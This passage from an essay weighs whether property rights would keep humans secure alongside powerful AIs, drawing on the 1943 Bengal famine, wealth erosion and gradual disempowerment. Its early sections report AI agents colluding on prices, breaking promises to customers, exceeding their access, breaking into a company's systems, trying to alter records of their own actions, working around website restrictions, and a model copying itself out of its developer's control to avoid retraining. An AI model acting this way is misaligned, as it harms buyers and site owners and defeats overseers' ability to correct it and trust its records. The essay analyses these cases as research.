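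A person selling through such a model would lose business to an AI seller. But the models responded to how a text was written and had no information about who owned the product, so anyone who let a chatbot write their advertisement would get the same advantage. This bias could put people without AI assistants out of business, but it is not evidence that models regard people as outsiders whom they may cheat.

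Price-fixing comes closer to a rule that binds only insiders, because the sellers cooperate with one another at the buyers' expense. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. The agents could not talk to each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion. For a product that costs 1 to make, two sellers who each maximized only their current round's profit would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The agents' prices settled well above the competitive price, and with one wording of the instructions their profits came close to a monopolist's. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Repeated dealing kept the sellers cooperating, as it does in Olson and in Salib and Goldstein, and it made the buyers worse off.

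A later test had more mixed results. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine in competition with other models and was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It talked all its competitors into charging the same prices. It also promised a customer a refund and didn't pay, which is how a skeptic would expect an AI to treat an outsider. But when its AI competitors asked it to recommend suppliers, it sent them to expensive ones. It cheated both humans and AIs when it could profit from doing so, which would give other AIs some reason to fear it.

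In July 2026 something similar happened outside a simulation. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, set up a way to message one another. They gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took private information. They then tried to alter the records of their actions. This shows that AIs can get around barriers meant to keep them apart and cooperate at an outside owner's expense. However, all the agents worked for one company on the same kind of task, so they had nothing to bargain over, and rivals with different goals would find it harder to cooperate.

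In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the harm minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. A restriction on a website is a small property rule, since it lets the owner decide how others may use the site. Claude broke such rules to finish tasks people had given it, with nothing to gain for itself, so the worry here is carelessness about owners more than greed.

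All of these systems were too weak to overpower the people who ran them. A model that behaves well while its developer can retrain it may behave differently when nobody can, and a model that misbehaves now may be making mistakes that a more capable one would avoid. None of the systems owned anything, so they lacked the savings that are supposed to make AIs careful about property. The researchers also didn't examine how bystanders responded. A better test of the skeptics' claim would have a second model watch one model cheat a person and then cheat another model in the same way, and would compare how willing the observer was to deal with the cheat after each. Researchers would still learn little about a far stronger AI, because it could work out what the test was for.

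### A proposed contract with AIs

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that people should bargain with AIs instead of relying on control. She says developers now make AIs choose between adopting human values and being destroyed or altered, which gives AIs a reason to hide what they want. She cites an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which, in one setting, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself out of its developer's control between 35% and 80% of the time when it had information that led it to expect retraining that conflicted with its values. Without that information, it did so 0.5% of the time.

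Her alternative is a "synthetic social contract" that gives AIs two rights. The first would make deleting an AI a crime. Under the second, each AI would own its program and the computing power it needs to exist, and could not lose either. The second right goes further than Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which AIs earn computing power by trading with humans. An AI with a guaranteed supply of computing power would have less to buy from people, although it would probably still want more.

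Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligence would keep to the contract after it no longer had to. She expects many AIs, built differently and running in different countries, which would want the law's protection against each other. She thinks that if one tried to take over, the others would join humans and act fast enough to stop it. This is plausible if an AI tries to rule everyone, since it would threaten all the others. The argument doesn't cover AIs that jointly decide to take only what humans own, because no AI would be a victim.

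Sekatskaya's other reasons would have to cover that case. One is that AIs need people to run power grids and supply chains, but this holds only until robots can do the work. She accepts that they eventually might, but replies that a war would still be a needless risk. Another is that an AI might care about people. She imagines a pill that would stop someone caring about babies, and says a decent person would refuse it even for a reward. An AI that cared about humans might likewise refuse to remove that concern from itself. This may well be true, but such an AI would protect humans with or without a contract, and somebody would first have to build it. She grants that no contract can guarantee peace.

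She also leaves open how the law should tell one AI from another when they can copy themselves. The answer would affect how much protection the contract gave. If a court registered a million copies of one model as separate owners, there would appear to be many owners with reason to fear a first robbery, when there was really only one, with no others to fear.

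## Whether honored property rights would be enough for human survival

Sekatskaya's contract would guarantee every AI the computing power it needs to exist, but property law doesn't guarantee people food. It protects what an owner has, whether or not she can live on it. So even if AIs held one another to the rules, and nobody took anything from a human without consent and full payment, people could still starve. Something close to this happened in Bengal in 1943, when perhaps three million people died.

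### Starving within the law

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explains famines by what people can lawfully get with what they have, which he calls their entitlements. A man may own a loaf because he paid for it, the money because he sold an umbrella, and the umbrella because he made it out of bamboo from land he inherited. He will starve if he can't get enough food by working, trading or claiming benefits, and no one gives him any. If he lives by selling one thing, the most food he can buy is the quantity he sells times its price, divided by the price of food.

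In one district of Bengal, then a province of British India, a male laborer earned 0.37 rupees a day in December 1941, enough for about five pounds of rice. In May 1943 he earned 0.50 rupees, enough for about a pound and a third. Sen traces the change to a wartime boom. The government was printing money to pay for military construction, so soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend and bid up the price of rice. Farm laborers' wages rose far more slowly. Farmers and traders then held back their stocks, hoping for still higher prices. By Sen's estimate, Bengal had about 9% more rice and wheat per person in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine.

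People who grew rice suffered least. A survey of 386 villages found that 1.3% of families who farmed their own land, or someone else's for a share of the crop, became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6% of farm laborers' families and 9.6% of fishermen's. Sharecroppers were often as poor as laborers, but they got their pay in rice.

The state protected shopkeepers' property throughout the famine, and people died in front of well-stocked food shops. Sen writes that such deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance". But in 1942 officials who feared a Japanese invasion removed boats that could carry more than ten people from much of the river delta, so many fishermen had lost their boats as well as their buying power. The farm laborers are a clearer case of people dying while their property rights were honored, because nobody had taken anything from them.

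Other scholars think that Bengal was short of rice. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, notes that even a normal harvest gave each adult man only about a pound of rice a day. In February 1943 a provincial minister estimated the coming year's supply at 6.9 million tons and the need at 9.3 million. The authorities blamed hoarders and searched the countryside that summer, but found little more than 300,000 tons, about twelve days' food for the province. If traders had been hiding a lot of rice, releasing it should also have made rice cheap in early 1944, but its price relative to other goods was about the same as two years before. The economist Saumik Paul, who studied land transfers during the famine, also accepts that the 1942 harvest failed.

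In an article for History Ireland, Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal could have managed the food shortfall in peacetime, and that the imperial government failed to make up for it. Other Indian provinces had restricted food exports, so in June 1943 rice cost about five times as much in one Bengal market as in a market in Sind, in the west of India. In September the war cabinet in London decided it could not spare ships to bring grain before the next Indian harvest.

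I think Ó Gráda has the better evidence on the harvest. But Sen's account of who starved doesn't depend on rice having been plentiful, because a shortage also raises prices, and the people with the least to sell go hungry first.

### An owner who gets outbid

Most of those who starved in Bengal owned little. Humans in an AI economy might start out owning a great deal, but they could still run out of money. Suppose an owner has 1,000, earns 5% a year and spends all 50 of it. If her necessities cost 20 a year at first and richer buyers push up their price by 10% a year, they will cost 50 after about 9.6 years. She then has to sell assets to eat, and she runs out of money in the 24th year.

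| What the owner does | When income stops covering necessities | When her money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Spends all her income, then sells assets | After 9.6 years | 24th year |
| Buys only necessities and reinvests the rest | 12th year | 26th year |
| The same, but earns 13% a year | Never | Never |
| Grows her own food on her own land | Never | Never |

Being thrifty gives her only two more years, because the price of necessities grows twice as fast as her savings. To be safe indefinitely, she needs a return about 2.2 percentage points higher than the growth rate of prices, since next year's necessities cost 22, or 2.2% of her wealth.

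She might well earn that much. Whatever made AIs rich enough to outbid her would probably also raise the return on capital, and someone who owned a small piece of everything would share in the gains. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that anyone could own a piece of everything. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries, because most of the growth went to factories, railways and other new kinds of capital that they were slow to buy. An index fund has the same weakness, since it holds large established companies and misses most startups.

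The essay also argues that transferring even a small part of all wealth to newcomers in each round of growth would greatly reduce the original owners' share over time. That share halves in 69 rounds if newcomers get 1% each time, and in seven if they get 10%. But the original owners can still grow richer as their share falls. If the economy doubles each round and they keep 90% of their share each time, after ten rounds they hold about a third of all wealth and are more than 350 times richer. Some readers made a similar point about the aristocrats, whose surviving heirs are still rich on average, though others replied that few of the old landowning families still live on their rents.

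The owner who grows her own food is in the Bengal sharecropper's position, and higher prices only make her surplus more valuable. But she may have to turn down high offers for her land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. If an AI covered half of a plot that size with solar panels, it might generate around 350,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $3,500 at a profit of one cent each. Grain from the whole plot might sell for a few hundred dollars. AIs that were short of electricity could therefore pay roughly ten times as much for land as farmers could. An owner could refuse to sell, but a tenant farmer would have to leave when the lease ended.

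### What nobody owns

People also need air they can breathe and temperatures they can survive, and nobody owns either. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. At present this comes to about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for every square meter of the Earth's surface, which is too little to matter. A hundred times as much would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to add roughly 3°C. A thousand times as much would probably make most of the planet too hot for people. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach the first level in 18 years and the second in 26. (Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Nuclear reactors add all of theirs.)

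An AI could run reactors that heated the planet without breaking anyone's property rights. A farmer can sue a neighbor whose smoke ruins his crops, but no court could trace a failed harvest to one data center among millions. Governments regulate this kind of harm partly because voters and lawmakers suffer from it too. AIs would have some reason to keep the planet cool, because heat makes computers harder to run, but machines can work at temperatures that kill people.

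The law could make the right to release waste heat into the atmosphere a form of property. If governments limited waste heat to half a watt per square meter and divided that allowance equally, each person would have about 31 kilowatts to rent out. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, that would bring in around $2,700 a year. Everyone would own something AIs wanted. The limit would keep the planet livable even if people sold their allowances, as long as someone enforced it against the AIs.

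### Signing it away

Courts will usually cancel a contract that one side obtained by fraud or threats, or from someone who couldn't understand it. A persuasive enough AI could get people to sign bad contracts without any of these. One commenter on the capital essay expects AIs that are good at dealing with people to get more out of them than today's economy would suggest. An AI would seldom make a bad bargain with a human, so humans would bear nearly all the losses from mistakes. If each owner had a 1% chance each year of signing away everything, about 39% would have done so after fifty years.

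People can lose their property through need as well as persuasion. Ó Gráda describes a huge increase in forced land transfers in Bengal during the famine, and Paul asks whether easier farm credit could have averted some of the disaster.

Shareholders can lose part of their stake without signing anything. According to the capital essay, investors have little practical control over those who run their companies. If AI managers lawfully issued themselves new shares equal to 5% of the existing total every year, an outside owner's percentage stake would halve in about fourteen years.

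The law could forbid people to sell some of what they own. Sen mentions that a person may have the right to enjoy the fruits of a property without the right to trade it, and some parents already use trusts this way for heirs they don't trust with money. But someone who can't sell also can't move her wealth from declining industries into growing ones, which, according to the capital essay, the aristocrats failed to do. A ban on selling would therefore suit farmland and water better than shares.

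People could also have their own AIs advise them. Another commenter thinks that if people could reliably make AIs loyal, humans would probably keep most of the capital, because every worker and manager would be devoted to enriching them.

### Owners of almost nothing

Taxes can also lawfully ruin an owner. If the woman with 1,000 paid a wealth tax of 2% a year, her income would fall to 30, and the cost of necessities would exceed it after 4.3 years instead of 9.6. Her government might impose such a tax on behalf of people who own less. By common estimates, the poorer half of humanity has about 2% of the world's private wealth, or a few thousand dollars each. A 5% return on that would be $100 to $200 a year. Most people now live on wages, and if AIs took their jobs, secure property rights would give them very little to live on.

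*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to catastrophe in which AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. This could happen even if AIs committed no injustice and prices didn't rise. The paper proposes managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's basic needs are met. People who lost their income this way would still depend on a government's willingness to provide for them.

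### Governments that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without them. Citizens pay the taxes, staff the offices, and make up the army and the police, where they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AIs did all of this, a government could neglect its people without losing revenue or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on what its citizens want.

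Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, doesn't require any AI to seize power or break a law. A company or government that replaces people with AI gains an advantage over those that don't. Companies that grow rich this way can then lobby for rules that favor further replacement. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps more comfortable than now, but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that only humans need, and people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is booming.

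Bengal's government favored the people it needed. Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output, and from 1942 official schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees there, and to their dependents. At the end of October 1943, the authorities decided to remove starving villagers from the city. Some of the villagers were in camps outside Calcutta that, according to critics, did more to keep people out of the city than to feed them.

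The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out conflict. In their scenarios, he writes, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technology and organize against it, which can change the technology's course. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

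Jedlička's criticism of the idea that people would drift into poverty without noticing is fair. Someone whose food bill rises by 10% a year will notice. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore be right about what happens to people who wait, even if Jedlička is right that many won't. The capital essay predicts that human political power will outlast human economic power, and that existing welfare states would pass on much of the new wealth.

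### A small share of a very large economy

Economic growth is the most common reason for optimism, and Hanson's hope that humans could live like rich retirees rests partly on it. For example, if AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and the human share of income fell to 1%, humans' total income would still be ten times what it is today.

This works for anything AIs can make more of, such as medicine or clothing, but growth creates no new land on Earth. When supply is fixed, buyers get shares in proportion to what they spend. Suppose AIs spend 2% of their income on land and humans spend half of theirs, because humans need land to grow food. The next table shows how much of the land humans could then rent, if all land were equally good. For comparison, today's crops take up about 12% of the Earth's ice-free land.

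| Human share of all income | Share of land humans could rent | Enough for today's cropland? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | Yes |
| 1% | 20% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | No |

The size of the economy doesn't affect this calculation. If AIs and humans both became a thousand times richer, rents would rise a thousandfold and each would end up with the same amount of land as before. A 1% share would be enough, although half of it would go on rent. People could get by with less land if they ate less meat or grew food indoors, but indoor farms need energy, which AIs would also want.

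AIs might also find most of what they want beyond Earth. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs with factories in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to people. But the capital essay estimates that building enough in space to capture most of the Sun's light would take centuries. Land and energy would become scarce earlier, while AIs were already rich but still confined to Earth.

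Retirees today also benefit from needing the same things as workers. Bakeries would exist without retirees because workers eat bread too. If AIs did the work, only humans would need farms, pharmacies and hospitals, and they would have to pay the whole cost of maintaining them. A few billion people with money to spend would still be a large market, so this would be a serious problem only if they became poor.

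### A public income and a right to eat

A tax on AIs could support people who own nothing, and it would not have to be heavy. Paying $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, which is most of the world's present output but only about 7% of an economy ten times as large. Patel's American worker already gives up a larger share of her salary to support the old. The payment would have to rise with the price of food, though, or recipients would go hungry as the laborers of Bengal did. Calcutta's employees were safer because they got grain at controlled prices and did not have to rely on a cash allowance.

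Sen credits government support with much of the absence of famine in rich countries. He thought Britain and America would have had widespread starvation without social security, given how high unemployment was when he wrote. He has also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because a free press and the threat of losing an election force leaders to act. Ó Gráda cites studies of Indian states after independence that found disaster relief was more generous where more people read newspapers and governments were more answerable to voters.

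Kulveit and colleagues reply that a public income shifts the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Oil-rich monarchies support their citizens generously without needing their taxes, but their rulers still rely on human soldiers and officials, many of them citizens, and no government has yet managed without people.

The law could also add rights to life and bodily safety, which would fill some of the gaps. A court that treated lethal heat as an injury could stop an AI from causing it, even though nobody owns the climate. But a right not to be killed doesn't entitle anyone to food. Bengal's laborers had that right, and nobody violated it by refusing to sell them rice they couldn't pay for. To survive being outbid, people would need a claim to food, water, energy and a livable climate that took priority over other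 people's purchases.

Assadi expects AIs to respect human property out of fear that their own would be taken next, but that fear would not protect a human's claim to food. An AI doesn't eat, so it could let a human go hungry without fearing the same for itself, and it would gain the use of land otherwise kept for human food. AIs might still honor the claim if they cared about people, or if people had made it part of the legal order while they still had bargaining power.

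India already had something like a right to relief in 1943. A Famine Code dating from 1883 obliged the government to organize relief and public works once it declared a famine. The government never declared one in Bengal. The governor, Sir Thomas Rutherford, explained to the viceroy that the government did not have enough food to provide the ration the code prescribed.
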